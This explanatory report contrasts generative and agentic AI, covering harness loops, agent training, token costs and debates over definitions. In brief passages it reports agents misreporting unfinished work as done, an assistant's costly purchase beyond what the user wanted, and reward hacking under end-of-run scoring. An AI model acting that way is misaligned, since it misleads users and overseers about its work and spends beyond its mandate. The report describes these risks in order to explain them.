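# Agentic AI: how it differs from generative AI, how it uses generative models, and the risks of long autonomous operation

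## Generative AI and agentic AI: the basic difference

Generative AI is software that produces new content, such as text, images, code, audio or video, in response to a request. Agentic AI is software that pursues a goal over many steps, choosing and carrying out actions with little human supervision. Most agentic systems in use today contain a generative model, usually one that produces text, and share its abilities and faults. The rest of the system turns the model's output into actions.

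### How a generative model works

*Statistical Methods in Generative AI* (Dobriban, 2025) defines generative models as "learned probability distributions one can sample from". A probability distribution gives every possible output a likelihood. For a model that makes pictures, the possible outputs are all the ways of colouring a grid of pixels. Nearly all of these look like noise, and a good model puts almost all the probability on the few that look like pictures. Learning means adjusting a neural network's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, until the model's distribution is close to that of a large collection of examples. Sampling means drawing an output at random, with likelier outputs drawn more often.

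Dobriban writes the whole process as Y ~ p(· | x), where x is the request, p is the model that supplies a distribution over answers, and Y is one draw from that distribution. Users steer the result through x. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025) applies the same account to images, text and audio. Dobriban extends it to biology, where a model can take an amino acid sequence as its request and return the protein's three-dimensional structure.

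A language model is a generative model that produces text one token at a time. A token is a word or a piece of a word ("encoded" might split into "en", "code" and "d"). The textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) illustrates this with the phrase "So long and thanks for". Its example model gives "all" a probability of 0.44 as the next word, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. If "all" is drawn, the software adds it to the text and runs the model again on the longer phrase, and now "the" has a probability of 0.77. The chance of getting "all the" from the original phrase is therefore 0.44 × 0.77, or about 0.34. Repeating this step several hundred times produces a page of prose. Generation stops when the model draws a special token that marks the end of the response.

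This procedure does not guarantee that the model will do what a user asks. Jurafsky and Martin describe an early model that was asked to translate "The small dog" into French and returned "The small dog crossed the road", which is a good continuation of the text but not a translation. Developers correct this by training the model further on many instructions paired with suitable responses, which makes an answer the most likely text to follow a question.

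Dobriban stresses that these models come with no guarantee of correctness, because all they do is sample. "The 9:14 to Brussels" can be a very probable string of tokens even if no such train runs. A model can also take into account only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window. Schneider's survey *Generative to Agentic AI* (2025, revised 2026) puts this limit at about 4,000 words for the ChatGPT of 2022 and at millions of tokens for newer models. A conversation doesn't change the model's parameters, so the model retains nothing from it afterwards.

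### From an itinerary to a booking

Suppose a user has to attend a conference in another city and wants a train and a hotel for under 400 euros in all. A generative system writes an itinerary with a morning train, a hotel near the venue, a price for each and a total below the limit. If the system has no access to a timetable, the prices are guesses based on its training data. The user then checks whether the train exists and the room is free, and pays for both.

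An agent can contain exactly the same model, with the addition of a harness, which is ordinary software that feeds the model information, carries out its actions, stores its notes and enforces limits. The harness gives the model the goal and a list of tools: a timetable search, a hotel site, a payment card, the user's calendar. The model still produces tokens, but some of them now form a tool call, which is output in a fixed format that the harness executes as an action. Jurafsky and Martin see no deeper technical change than the addition of actions to the set of things the model can generate.

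The model produces a search, the harness runs it and puts the results into the model's context window, and the model uses them to produce the next step. After comparing a dozen combinations, the agent books a return ticket for 160 euros and a room for 210. Two days before departure, the harness runs a scheduled check and finds that the railway has cancelled the outbound train. The agent claims the refund, finds another connection for 180 euros, confirms that the new total of 390 is still within the limit, rebooks and sends the user the new times.

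The agent's environment is everything it can observe and change, which here means the booking sites, the card balance and the calendar. The agent also needs memory, because days pass between the booking and the cancellation. The model itself doesn't retain the booking reference or the remaining budget, so the harness has to keep them in a file. A run is everything from the user's request until the agent stops. The glossary in *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) distinguishes an agent from a single prompt or a fixed workflow by its repeated cycle of gathering context, acting and observing the outcome.

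### What changes for the user

When a generative system writes an itinerary, it produces one reply and the user takes every next step. In an agent, the result of one step triggers the next. Schneider writes that generative systems need specific directions for each interaction, while agents can work from a high-level goal and fill in the steps. This can save the user work, but Schneider also points out that specifying an agent for every eventuality is more demanding than writing a prompt for a narrow task. For example, the user may not have said whether "under 400 euros" includes breakfast or whether a non-refundable fare is acceptable. Someone reading an itinerary can quickly settle such questions before spending any money, but an agent may buy something without knowing the answers.

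Unlike the itinerary, which changes nothing outside the conversation, the agent's run spends money and books a seat and a room. Some agents leave the user nothing to read. Schneider's examples include managing an electricity grid and scheduling a company's computing resources. Even when an agent ends with a message that everything is booked, that message is also generated text and is no more guaranteed to be accurate than the itinerary, so confirming the bookings requires checking the railway's and the hotel's records.

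It is also harder to tell when an agent has finished. A reply ends at the end-of-response token, usually within seconds or minutes, whereas a run ends when the goal appears to be met, the harness reaches a limit on time or spending, or a person steps in. In the conference example, the task seemed finished once the train was booked, but the cancellation reopened it, and a careful user might want the agent to keep watch until the journey home. Schneider mentions personal agents whose harnesses operate around the clock.

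An agent's mistakes can also be harder to catch and undo. A wrong itinerary wastes a few minutes if the user notices before paying. *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, a 2023 OpenAI white paper by Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues, gives the hypothetical example of an assistant whose user asks for supplies for a Japanese cheesecake. The assistant buys an expensive plane ticket to Japan, and the user notices too late for a refund. The mistake is costly because the purchase is hard to undo and nobody reviewed it beforehand. Text can also do serious harm, for instance when someone follows bad medical advice, but that person has had a chance to judge the advice before acting on it. Human oversight, meaning people's ability to understand, approve, interrupt, correct or undo what a system does, takes almost no extra work when the system only writes an itinerary, but somebody has to build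 it into an agent.

### How far Schneider's comparison holds

Schneider distinguishes agentic from generative AI by five characteristics: reasoning, interaction, the ability to carry out many-step tasks, adaptability and autonomy. Schneider argues that the last three depend heavily on the first two, and adds learning from experience as a further difference. Interaction clearly separates a model that writes a travel itinerary from an agent that books the trip. Reasoning is a less reliable dividing line, because Schneider counts models that plan and check their work at length as part of agentic AI, even though such a model may reason for ten minutes and only return an itinerary. Much of the contrast is also with early generative systems such as the ChatGPT of 2022, which makes the gap look wider than it is between a current chat assistant and an agent.

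The survey's performance figures should be read with the same care, because they measure the value of longer reasoning, not what a model gains from tools or from the chance to act, see the result and try again. On ARC, a set of puzzles that most people find easy, raising a model's reasoning effort from none to high improved results by more than 35 per cent. On MMLU, a large multiple-choice test of knowledge that is now mostly solved, reasoning improved results only slightly and used much more computing power. Translation also improved little. Still, these results give some reason to think that a user who wants only a list of sights near the conference venue doesn't need an agent.

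### A working definition

Shavit and colleagues at OpenAI define agentic AI systems as "AI systems that can pursue complex goals with limited direct supervision". This report uses their definition because it is short and does not depend on any particular technology, but other organisations define the term differently. The OECD's *Can we create a clear understanding of what agentic AI is*, for example, generally reserves "agentic AI" for several co-ordinated agents, whereas a single AI travel agent qualifies under OpenAI's definition.

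Under this definition, being agentic is a matter of degree, with no clear line between agents and other AI systems. The degree depends on four components, which the conference trip can illustrate. Goal complexity rises from finding one train to arranging a whole trip within a budget. Environmental complexity rises from one railway's website to several sites with different rules. Adaptability is how well the agent responds when something unexpected happens, such as the train being cancelled. Independent execution is greater when the agent needs the user's help less often. A system can score high on one component and low on another.

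Readers of the definition disagree about where an agent's goals come from. Schneider takes it to allow an agent to choose its own problems. Shavit and colleagues write that they generally have in mind systems pursuing goals that humans define, and they treat being agentic as separate from being conscious, self-motivated or human-like in manner. The travel agent, for example, decides for itself to look for a replacement train, but only because a person wanted to get to a conference.

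### Autonomy and agency

"Limited direct supervision" describes autonomy, the extent to which a system acts without a person deciding or approving each step. Agency is the capacity to choose actions in pursuit of a goal. People often use the two words interchangeably, but a thermostat has plenty of autonomy and little agency. It can run unattended for years, yet it only compares the room's temperature with a set value and switches the heating on or off. If someone leaves a window open in January, it can only keep heating the room.

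The thermostat is a recurring example in the literature. An OECD working paper from February 2026 cites it as something that operates independently but cannot reason about goals, according to a trade-press account, PPC Land's *OECD maps what agentic AI actually is*. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) classes the thermostat as merely reactive, with any model of the room's physics implicit in its design. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) grants that it gets a kind of feedback by sensing the effect of its own switching, but finds that it cannot revise what it does.

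An agent can also have considerable agency but little autonomy. If the travel agent has to ask the user before every payment, it can still search, compare, plan around a cancellation and propose a new route. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) ties agency partly to tools, so an agent that can call only a calculator has little agency, however rarely it consults anyone. The paper defines autonomy as the extent to which designers intend an agent to operate without user involvement, so people choose how much autonomy an agent has. Removing the approval step before payments would raise the travel agent's autonomy without changing its abilities.

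Some definitions of agency are stricter. The OECD paper's definition, as PPC Land reports it, includes setting goals independently. The travel agent would meet that criterion only if intermediate goals count, such as finding another train.

### Where the two kinds overlap

A chatbot that searches the web falls between the itinerary writer and the travel agent. It chooses a query, reads the results, perhaps searches again and then answers. It uses a tool in a short loop, but it changes almost nothing in its environment and stops after one reply. Schneider notes that early generative systems could already use calculators and databases, and that commercial products soon adopted retrieval-augmented generation, in which software fetches relevant documents and adds them to the model's input before it answers. Developers extended these abilities gradually.

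Product labels are a poor guide to how agentic a system is. The ICO, Britain's data protection regulator, has seen the term "AI agents" applied to chatbots with no connection to external tools. Knowing what a system's tools can change, and who has to approve the change, is more informative.

Agents are also much older than language models. The ICO cites software that monitors stock and reorders it automatically, and describes earlier agents as typically specialised and confined to preset limits. Shavit and colleagues count Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, as an earlier generation of agentic system. It pursued a difficult goal over many moves without explicitly reasoning in language, and its environment was a chessboard.

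Language models widened the range of work that people can hand over. An agent built on one can take instructions in ordinary language, handle material that wasn't prepared for a machine, and draw on general knowledge from its training. The ICO warns that it can also make up facts and state wrong answers confidently. Tools help with this, but Dobriban observes that a sampling-based model still determines how they are used. For example, a timetable search may return accurate train times for the wrong day because the model entered the wrong date.

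## The loop that turns a generative model into an agent

A harness turns a language model into an agent by calling it repeatedly, each time adding the result of the last action to its context. De Macedo (2026), in *What makes a harness a harness*, lists four requirements for a harness: a loop, tools, context management, and at least one control that works whether or not the model obeys. Without the loop, the system answers only once, and without tools it can't see or change anything outside its context window. If nothing manages the context, old results pile up and crowd out the useful ones. Without a control, nobody can tell whether the agent did what it reports in its final message.

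### One cycle, step by step

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the cycle in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The harness first assembles the context from general instructions, a definition of each tool, the rules on which folders the agent may change and when it must ask for permission, a note of the current folder, and finally the user's request.

The model then generates reasoning, followed by either a tool call or a message to the user. For the conference trip, a tool call might be `search_trains(to: "Brussels", date: "12 May")`. The harness checks the call before running the search.

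The checks differ between harnesses. In Anthropic's toolkit for building agents on its Claude models, developers can list tools that run without approval and tools that the harness always blocks. Other calls may go to a person for approval. When the harness blocks a call, it returns a rejection message in place of the result, and the model usually tries something else or reports that it can't continue.

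The harness adds the result to the context and calls the model again. GitHub's *The agent loop* describes the same procedure for the Copilot agent, with one model call per cycle and the full history in every call. The loop normally ends when the model produces a message without a tool call. The harness can also end it when the run reaches a limit on cycles or spending. Anthropic's harness checks spending against the limit only after each response arrives, so a run can go slightly over budget.

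The pseudocode below includes a check for an overlong context, as the harness in *Agents' Last Exam* (2026) does.

```
context = instructions + tool definitions + saved notes + user's goal

repeat:
    if context is too long:
        context = instructions + tool definitions + summary of the rest

    output = model(context)        # reasoning, then a tool call or a message
    context = context + output

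    if output contains no tool call:
        stop and return the message

    if the rules forbid the call:
        result = "refused"
    else:
        result = execute(call)
    context = context + result

    if cycles or spending have reached the limit:
        stop and report the limit
```

### The conference trip in six cycles

Suppose the harness refuses any payment that would bring the trip's total to the user's limit of 400 euros or more.

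| Cycle | What the model requests | What the harness does | Result added to the context |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Read the calendar | Runs it without asking | Conference on 12 and 13 May |
| 2 | Search trains and hotels | Runs both searches at once | Three return connections, four rooms |
| 3 | Book a return ticket for 160 euros | Finds the total of 160 within the limit and pays | Booking reference |
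| 4 | Book a room for 210 euros | Finds the total of 370 within the limit and submits the form | Error: guest name missing |
| 5 | Book the same room under the user's name | Repeats the check and pays | Confirmation |
| 6 | Nothing; it writes that the trip is booked for 370 euros | Saves both references and ends the loop | None |

The model compares the twelve combinations in its reasoning before cycle 3. The two searches can run at the same time because neither changes anything. Anthropic's harness runs tools one at a time if they change something, to avoid conflicts.

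Nobody had programmed a response to the missing name in cycle 4. The error message was added to the context, which made a corrected booking a likely output from the model. After the railway's cancellation, the harness restarted the loop with the cancellation notice and the saved references in the context.

### One step and many steps

Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, express the difference between answering and acting in the mathematics of reinforcement learning, a method in which a system learns from scores on its own attempts. When developers train a model on single answers, there is one state, s₀, which is the prompt. The model takes one action, a, which is the whole answer. It receives a score, r(a), and the task is over. The horizon T, meaning the number of steps, is 1. Training looks for the parameters θ that maximise

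J(θ) = E[r(a)]

where E stands for the average over answers drawn from the model.

An agent faces a partially observable Markov decision process with T greater than 1. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action, and not on how the process got there. The symbols are:

- sₜ is the state at step t, which is everything in the environment that bears on the task, such as the seats left, the prices and the card balance.
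- oₜ = O(sₜ) is the observation, the part of the state that the agent sees. O is the function that picks it out.
- aₜ is the action, either text or a tool call.
- P(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ) is the probability of each possible next state, given the present state and the action.
- R(sₜ, aₜ) is the reward for the step. It can be a reward for finishing the task, a smaller one for progress, or zero.
- γ is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less.

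Training now maximises

J(θ) = E[Σ γᵗ R(sₜ, aₜ)]

where the sum runs from t = 0 to t = T − 1 and the average is over whole runs.

In cycle 3 of the trip, the payment changes the state. The agent has less than 240 euros left for the room, and another train would have left it a different amount. The process is partially observable because a search shows prices at one moment, and another traveller may buy the last seat before the agent does. A single observation is rarely enough to act on, so the harness also supplies the history.

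T = 1 when a whole answer counts as one action. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Chenchen Zhang, 2026) instead treats each token as an action, which gives a hard mathematics problem 30,000 steps or more. Even then, the next state is just the text so far plus one token, whereas in the trip it depends on the railway and the hotel. The environment's influence on the next state therefore distinguishes the two cases better than the number of steps does.

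### From ReAct to trained agents

The loop's best-known early form is ReAct, short for reasoning and acting. In *ReAct*, Yao, Zhao and colleagues (2022) put a few worked examples into the context of PaLM-540B, a Google language model, and left its parameters unchanged. Each example was a human-written sequence of thoughts, actions and observations. A thought is text that changes nothing in the environment but stays in the context for later steps. For factual questions, the model had three actions: search Wikipedia, look up a phrase on the page, and finish with an answer.

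The results on factual questions were mixed. On HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from several articles, ReAct got 27.4 per cent right, against 25.7 per cent for acting without thoughts and 29.4 per cent for reasoning without actions. On FEVER, a fact-checking test, it beat both, with 60.9 per cent against 58.9 and 56.3. The gains were much larger on ALFWorld, a set of household tasks in a text-based simulation, and WebShop, a simulated online shop. ReAct's success rates there were 34 and 10 percentage points higher than those of systems trained on thousands of examples.

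*ReAct* credited these gains to interleaving thought and action. *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) disputes this, attributing the performance to how closely the worked examples resembled the test tasks. In its experiments, changes as small as substituting synonyms in the examples affected performance. If that is right, the loop worked, but a prompt was a fragile way to teach a model to use it.

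Developers now train models directly for the loop, often starting with imitation. They collect successful runs and adjust the model to make the recorded action more probable in each recorded situation. *Agentic Critical Training* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives the quantity to minimise as −E[log π(a | s)], where π(a | s) is the probability the model gives to the recorded action a in context s. Yao and colleagues had already tried this on smaller models. ReAct was the worst of their four methods on these models with prompting alone, but the best after training on 3,000 runs.

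Liu and colleagues point out that imitation shows a model what the expert did, but not which alternatives were worse or why. For example, a recording of someone buying a refundable ticket doesn't show what would have happened if they had bought a cheaper, non-refundable one.

Reinforcement learning lets the model find out by trying. Xi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *AgentGym-RL*, have a model attempt whole tasks in simulated websites, games and laboratories. At the end of each run, the environment returns a score between 0 and 1. Training then follows the gradient

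∇J(θ) = E[r(τ) Σ ∇log π(aₖ | sₖ)]

where τ is a whole run, r(τ) is its score, the sum is over all steps k, and ∇ is the direction in which to change the parameters. In effect, each action becomes more probable in proportion to the score of the run that contained it. Xi and colleagues allowed only short runs at first and lengthened them in stages, because training with long runs was prone to collapse. Their method raised the scores of open models such as the 7-billion-parameter Qwen-2.5 by an average of 33.65 points, to the level of much larger commercial models of 2025 on the same tasks.

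Liu and colleagues tested the two kinds of training separately on Qwen3-8B, another small open model. The figures are success rates in per cent, except for ScienceWorld, a set of simulated experiments, where they are average scores out of 100.

| Method | ALFWorld | WebShop | ScienceWorld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting with reasoning | 50.0 | 15.5 | 18.7 |
| Imitation | 85.7 | 28.0 | 21.9 |
| Imitation, then reinforcement learning | 94.3 | 39.5 | 30.5 |

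Imitation accounts for most of the gain on the household tasks, but on ScienceWorld reinforcement learning adds more than imitation does. A further stage, in which the model practised choosing between the expert's action and one of its own, raised all three figures again, to 96.2, 42.8 and 34.6. These are small models in simulated settings, so the order of the methods is more informative than the scores. A score at the end of a run also rewards whatever the grader happens to accept, which makes reward hacking possible.

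### Which step earned the reward

The gradient formula multiplies every step of a run by the same number, r(τ). Working out which steps were responsible for that number is the credit assignment problem. It gets harder as runs get longer, and Chenchen Zhang's survey gives a range of 10 to more than 100 turns for agent runs. In one set-up on SWE-bench, a collection of real software bugs, runs averaged about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens.

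A common algorithm, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), runs the same task several times and compares each score with the group's average. If an agent tries to book the trip eight times and succeeds twice, the average is 0.25, so before any rescaling each successful run gets +0.75 and each failed run gets −0.25. GRPO gives every token in a run the same value, as *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) notes. If the agent enters the wrong date at turn 3 but does everything else correctly, the correct steps receive the same penalty as the mistake. This partly evens out over many runs, because the wrong date turns up more often in failures, but repeating long runs takes a lot of compute.

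A more exact method is to return to the moment before a step, try a different action, and run both versions to the end. Chenchen Zhang proves that the average difference in reward is an unbiased measure of the step's effect, provided that the experimenter restores the same state each time and keeps the same rules for everything after the step. Zhang also proves that a written record of the run may not be enough to tell even whether a step helped or hurt. *Targeting Pivotal Decisions for Credit Assignment in Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reduces the work by having a second model pick one segment that probably mattered and replaying the run only from there. An experimenter can restore the earlier state in a simulated shop, but not on a real railway where the agent has bought the last seat.

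In *Retrospective Progress-Aware Self-Refinement for LLM Agent Training*, Ma, Zheng and colleagues (2026) avoid replays by having the agent reread its finished run, knowing the outcome, and estimate how far the task had progressed at each step. Hindsight seems to matter. In a pilot on WebShop, asking GPT-5.1 to estimate its progress during the run lowered its success rate from 42.8 to 36.3 per cent, while giving it examples that a model had annotated after the fact raised the rate to 47.3 per cent. Training on such estimates improved WebShop results by up to 11.57 percentage points, though the paper does not establish that the estimates are accurate.

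### Models and harnesses in 2026

The basic loop has barely changed since 2022. *SkVM* (2026) still describes agents as running a ReAct loop inside harnesses such as Claude Code, OpenCode and OpenClaw. But much of the skill has moved from the prompt into the model.

*System Optimizations for Cost-Efficient Agent Harnesses* (Park, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested this by running several current models on 100 programming and command-line tasks in four harnesses. Claude Code supplies about 12,800 tokens of instructions and tool definitions. The simplest harness had no instructions and supplied only a command line and a way to submit the result. It was about as accurate as Claude Code and Codex, and more accurate with some models. The two commercial harnesses could cost twice as much, partly because many of their instructions concern the user's experience, such as how to present results on the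 screen.

The harness can still matter. The benchmark runs averaged between 8 and 72 steps, depending on the model and benchmark, while the records of real use that Park and colleagues examined averaged 84 and 87. Test accuracy is also a poor measure of a harness's permission checks. *Don't Blame the Large Language Model* (2026) points out that a harness update can change an agent's behaviour without changing the model, by altering which tools are available, how context is handled or how the loop ends. Developers have also reportedly trained some models for particular harnesses, which makes it harder to judge the model and harness separately.

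### What a long run costs

Because the harness supplies the whole context at every call, the amount of reading grows quickly. Suppose that each step adds 2,000 tokens. The first call reads 2,000 tokens, the second 4,000 and the fiftieth 100,000. In total, the model reads

2,000 × (1 + 2 + … + 50) = 2,000 × 1,275 = 2,550,000 tokens

although the final context contains only 100,000. A run of 100 steps reads 10.1 million, so doubling the length roughly quadruples the reading. Instructions and tool definitions come on top. Claude Code's 12,800 tokens add another 640,000 over 50 calls.

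Caching makes this affordable. When a call begins with exactly the same text as an earlier one, the provider can reuse the stored results of processing that text and charge much less for it. For Claude Opus 5.5, Park and colleagues paid $4.40 per million tokens of ordinary input, $5.50 per million for input that the provider also stored in the cache, and $0.22 per million for input read from the cache. At these prices, input for the 50-step run would cost $11.22 without a cache. With one, storing 100,000 new tokens costs $0.55 and rereading the other 2.45 million costs $0.54, for a total of $1.09.

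Bolin writes that with caching, the work of running the model grows in proportion to the length of the conversation instead of its square. That holds for processing new text, but the charge for rereading earlier text still grows with the square. With caching, 100 steps cost $3.28, three times as much as 50. Rereading also takes energy, because the hardware must read the stored results for every token the model generates.

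In real use, nearly all the tokens an agent processes are reread. *Re-Reading Is Not Free* (Vartziotis, Peranidze and colleagues, 2026) analysed 993 million tokens from ten weeks of one engineer's work with Claude Code. Cached rereading made up 94.8 per cent of them, or about 260 tokens for each one the model wrote. In the longer sessions, the average amount reread per call rose from 70,000 tokens in the first tenth of the session to 372,000 in the last. One engineer's habits may not be typical, but Park and colleagues found the same pattern in larger collections, where cached reading reached 73 per cent of the cost in the longest runs.

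The cache works only if the beginning of the context stays identical. An early version of Codex sometimes listed its tools in a different order, which Bolin reports was enough to cause cache misses. Harnesses therefore tend to add new information at the end of the context. If the user changes the agent's permissions partway through, Codex appends a message with the new rules and leaves the old ones in place.

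The context eventually has to shrink anyway, because at 2,000 tokens a step, even a million-token window is full after 500 steps. The usual remedy is compaction, in which the harness replaces the older history with a summary. If it compacts the example run after step 25, reducing 50,000 tokens to 5,000, the total number of tokens the model reads falls from 2.55 million to about 1.48 million, including the call that writes the summary.

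Anthropic warns that compaction may drop specific instructions from early in a conversation. If the user said at the start that the fare must be refundable, the agent may no longer have that instruction by the time it books a replacement for the cancelled train. Anthropic advises keeping lasting rules in a file that the harness inserts into every call.

Removing material doesn't always save money either. Park and colleagues found that agents later used only 27 per cent of the tokens that tools returned, which suggests that much could be cut, but the harness has to make the cuts before it is clear which tokens the agent will need. *The AI Era's Lines of Code?* (2026) cites an experiment in which removing 38.4 per cent of tool output raised the cost by 6.8 per cent, because the agent took extra turns to recover what had been removed.

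### Where the loop breaks

The pseudocode doesn't compare one cycle with the last, so an agent can send the same failing request until it reaches a limit. Yao and colleagues saw this in 2022, when ReAct sometimes repeated its earlier thoughts and actions and could not stop. It still happens. *PrefixGuard* (2026) reports a review of 500 failed runs, 119 of which contained at least two failed attempts to fix the same problem. AI agents did most of the reviewing, and the count doesn't show that the repetition caused the failures.

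A harness can detect identical calls with a few lines of code, but repeated searches that differ by one word are harder to detect. A run's length alone is not a reliable warning sign either. *Failure as a Process* (2026) cites a study of 9,374 runs in which longer runs failed more often overall, but less often after the researchers accounted for task difficulty.

Agents also stop too early. The loop ends when the model writes a message without a tool call, whether or not the work is complete. After the error in cycle 4, the model could have written "Your trip is booked", and the harness would have ended the run with no hotel room booked. *Beyond Ideal Instruction* (2026) finds that when the user's wishes are unclear, models often stop and wait for clarification when they could have inferred the answer. Agents can also carry on after the task is done. In the runs analysed in *Think Locally,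 Explain Globally* (2026), agents failed to recognise completion twice as often as they stopped early, at 12.4 per cent against 6.2.

When stronger models fail, they more often finish normally but with the wrong result. *WorldBench* (2026), a test of agents in several languages, found that hitting the step limit accounted for up to 43 per cent of failures among the smallest models, while wrong output was the largest category of failure for the stronger ones.

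An agent can go wrong by misreading a result. In an example from Ma and colleagues, an agent shopping on WebShop thought a colour was already selected when the page only offered it as an option, and judged the task 80 per cent complete. The harness had delivered the page correctly, so the agent got no error message. The false statement then stays in the context and influences every later step. De Macedo's remedy is to have the harness check the agent's claims against the environment with ordinary code before accepting its final message.

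## Why agentic AI has no settled definition

Nearly all current agents run some version of the loop, yet people still disagree about which systems are agentic. "Generative" is easier to apply because it describes a system's output, regardless of how it is used. "Agentic" describes how a whole system behaves in its setting, so inspecting the model is not enough. If the user takes the payment card away from the agent that booked the conference trip, the model stays the same, but the system can now only search and recommend. To classify the system, someone has to look at its tools, harness, environment and supervision, and decide how much each matters.

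NICT's *Agentic AI Project*, part of an international study at a Japanese research institute, states that agentic AI has no unified definition. *The AI Agent Index* (2025), a catalogue of agentic systems, reports that "AI agent" has no widely accepted definition either.

### Definitions in words

In *Is It an Agent, or Just a Program?* (1996), Stan Franklin and Art Graesser defined an autonomous agent as a system that senses its environment and acts on it over time, in pursuit of its own agenda, so that its actions affect what it senses later. A thermostat qualifies because heating the room changes its next temperature reading, but a payroll program doesn't, because it runs once and its output doesn't normally change its next input. *A Systematic Approach to Artificial Agents* (2009) quotes a similar idea from the older literature, that persistence distinguishes agents from subroutines, which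 run only when another part of the program calls them.

The travel agent meets this definition easily, but so does the thermostat, and a yes-or-no definition can't express how far apart they are. Chan, Salganik and colleagues (2023), in *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems*, treat agency as a matter of degree. They name four properties that increase it, especially in combination:

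- Underspecification is the degree to which a system can accomplish a goal without instructions on how to do it.
- Directness of impact is the degree to which its actions affect the world with no person in between.
- Goal-directedness is the degree to which it acts as if its designers had built or trained it for a particular measurable objective.
- Long-term planning is the degree to which its decisions depend on one another over time, or rest on predictions about the distant future.

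A literature review can be done with a more or less agentic system. With a search engine, the user types the queries, follows the references, reads the papers and compiles the notes. A more agentic system needs only the topic and finds the relevant papers itself, which the user may not be able to specify.

Chan and colleagues don't say how to weigh the properties against each other. A trading program that follows fixed rules has a very direct impact but does no planning, while an AI research assistant might plan for days but need approval before changing anything. Either could count as more agentic. *The AI Agent Index* uses the same four properties and looks for systems that combine them "to some significant degree", which leaves the cut-off to the compilers' judgement.

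"Autonomy" also has competing meanings. Chan and colleagues quote one definition, the ability to operate for a long time without a human operator, which would make many factory robots highly autonomous. They also quote the standard AI textbook by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, in which a system lacks autonomy to the extent that it relies on its designer's knowledge instead of its own experience. By that definition, a robot that repeats the same weld all day has almost no autonomy. Chan and colleagues call such robots autonomous but not agentic, because their actions affect only the product they are making.

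*The Term 'Agent' Has Been Diluted* (2025) traces the confusion to research fields that each adapted the word to their own needs. It adds that since language models became widespread, people have used "agent" and "agentic" interchangeably, which makes it harder to compare systems and reproduce results.

The OECD's February 2026 working paper, *The agentic AI landscape and its conceptual foundations*, compares definitions element by element. According to PPC Land, all 18 sources it compares mention objectives and outputs, and most mention autonomy. Many, but not all, mention adaptiveness and influence on the environment, and only 4 mention data or input. These are definitions of AI agents, which the OECD distinguishes from agentic AI.

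All the sources include objectives and outputs, but these don't distinguish agents from other AI systems. Both are part of the OECD's definition of any AI system, so even a spam filter has them. The elements that could distinguish an agent from a spam filter are missing from some of the sources.

### Does agentic AI need several agents?

Sapkota, Roumeliotis and Karkee (2025), in *AI Agents vs. Agentic AI*, use the two terms for successive stages of development. In their account, developers first built AI agents by giving single language models tools. By late 2023 the field had moved on to agentic AI, in which several specialised agents divide up a goal, communicate and co-ordinate their work. The paper classes email filtering and customer support as uses of AI agents, and co-ordinated robots and teams of research assistants as uses of agentic AI.

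The OECD makes a similar distinction, but only as a general rule. Inria (2026), a French research institute, goes further and finds multi-agent collaboration in all the definitions it reviews, but these include those of the OECD and of Sapkota and colleagues.

One argument for the distinction is practical. Sapkota and colleagues point out that teams of agents can fail in ways a single agent can't. For instance, agents can work at cross purposes, or one can pass its error to the others. Developers therefore need different tests and safety measures for teams.

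The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees data protection in EU institutions, and a European Commission report both define agentic AI as several co-ordinated agents. In *Mind the Gap*, Osmond and Jego (2026) call this a category error. They argue that a single language model that runs in a loop and can write to a live database is highly agentic, while a group of models that only exchange messages can do very little. The damage an agent can do depends on its permissions and whether it runs in a loop, not on how many models take part.

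Osmond and Jego have the stronger argument. Suppose one agent books the train and the hotel, while a second version of the system splits the work among separate train, hotel and budget agents. If both versions have the same tools and approval rules and make the same bookings, the user has no reason to call only one of them agentic. Some harnesses also let an agent start helpers partway through a run, so under the narrower definition a system could become agentic at step 12 and stop being agentic at step 20.

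Sapkota and colleagues' example of Anthropic's Computer Use raises the same difficulty. They class it as an AI agent, although this single model can operate a computer, do open-ended research, and build and test software. "Multi-agent system" already describes a team of agents more exactly, and people who argue that such teams need separate tests for practical reasons can use that term.

### The term in law

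Osmond and Jego found no widely adopted, binding definition of agentic AI in major treaties, statutes or regulations as of March 2026. The EU AI Act covers agents under its general definition of an AI system as one that operates with "varying levels of autonomy" and infers from its input how to produce outputs such as predictions or decisions. The itinerary writer and the travel agent both fit this definition. The Act also relies on a system's intended purpose, which Osmond and Jego consider a poor fit for software that works out its own steps.

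The AI risk framework of NIST, the American standards institute, has no separate definition of agentic AI. It describes arrangements between people and AI as ranging from fully autonomous to fully manual. Britain's ICO says the term has no formal legal definition and offers only a working description of systems that combine language models with other tools to plan and act.

Some governments define the term in guidance that isn't legally binding. New Zealand's 2025 guidance for businesses describes it as software that performs tasks for a user by designing its own workflow and using the available tools. The New South Wales government describes an AI agent as software that adapts continuously through learning. Taken literally, this definition would exclude the travel agent, whose model doesn't learn as it works. Osmond and Jego think the government mistook the harness's stored notes for learning.

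Their survey has limits. Its eleven sources include an academic working paper and a bank's press release, and it takes its technical standard from the publications of six AI companies, so it partly measures how far regulators depart from industry usage. For Singapore, it examines a general AI framework from 2020. According to *The Agentic Enterprise*, an online guide for businesses, Singapore published a separate framework for agentic AI in January 2026.

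The word "agent" also has a much older legal meaning. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (2025) explains that a legal agent extends the legal personality of the person it acts for, whereas in computer science an agent is a tool that extends what someone can do. Calling a program an agent doesn't by itself give it the legal role that a human travel agent has.

### Is autonomy a structure or a scale?

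Osmond and Jego object mainly that the EU and NIST texts treat autonomy as a scale. In their view, a system becomes autonomous when developers change its structure by putting the model in a loop and connecting it to tools. A chatbot without a loop just waits for the next message when its user leaves the room, so being left alone doesn't make it an agent.

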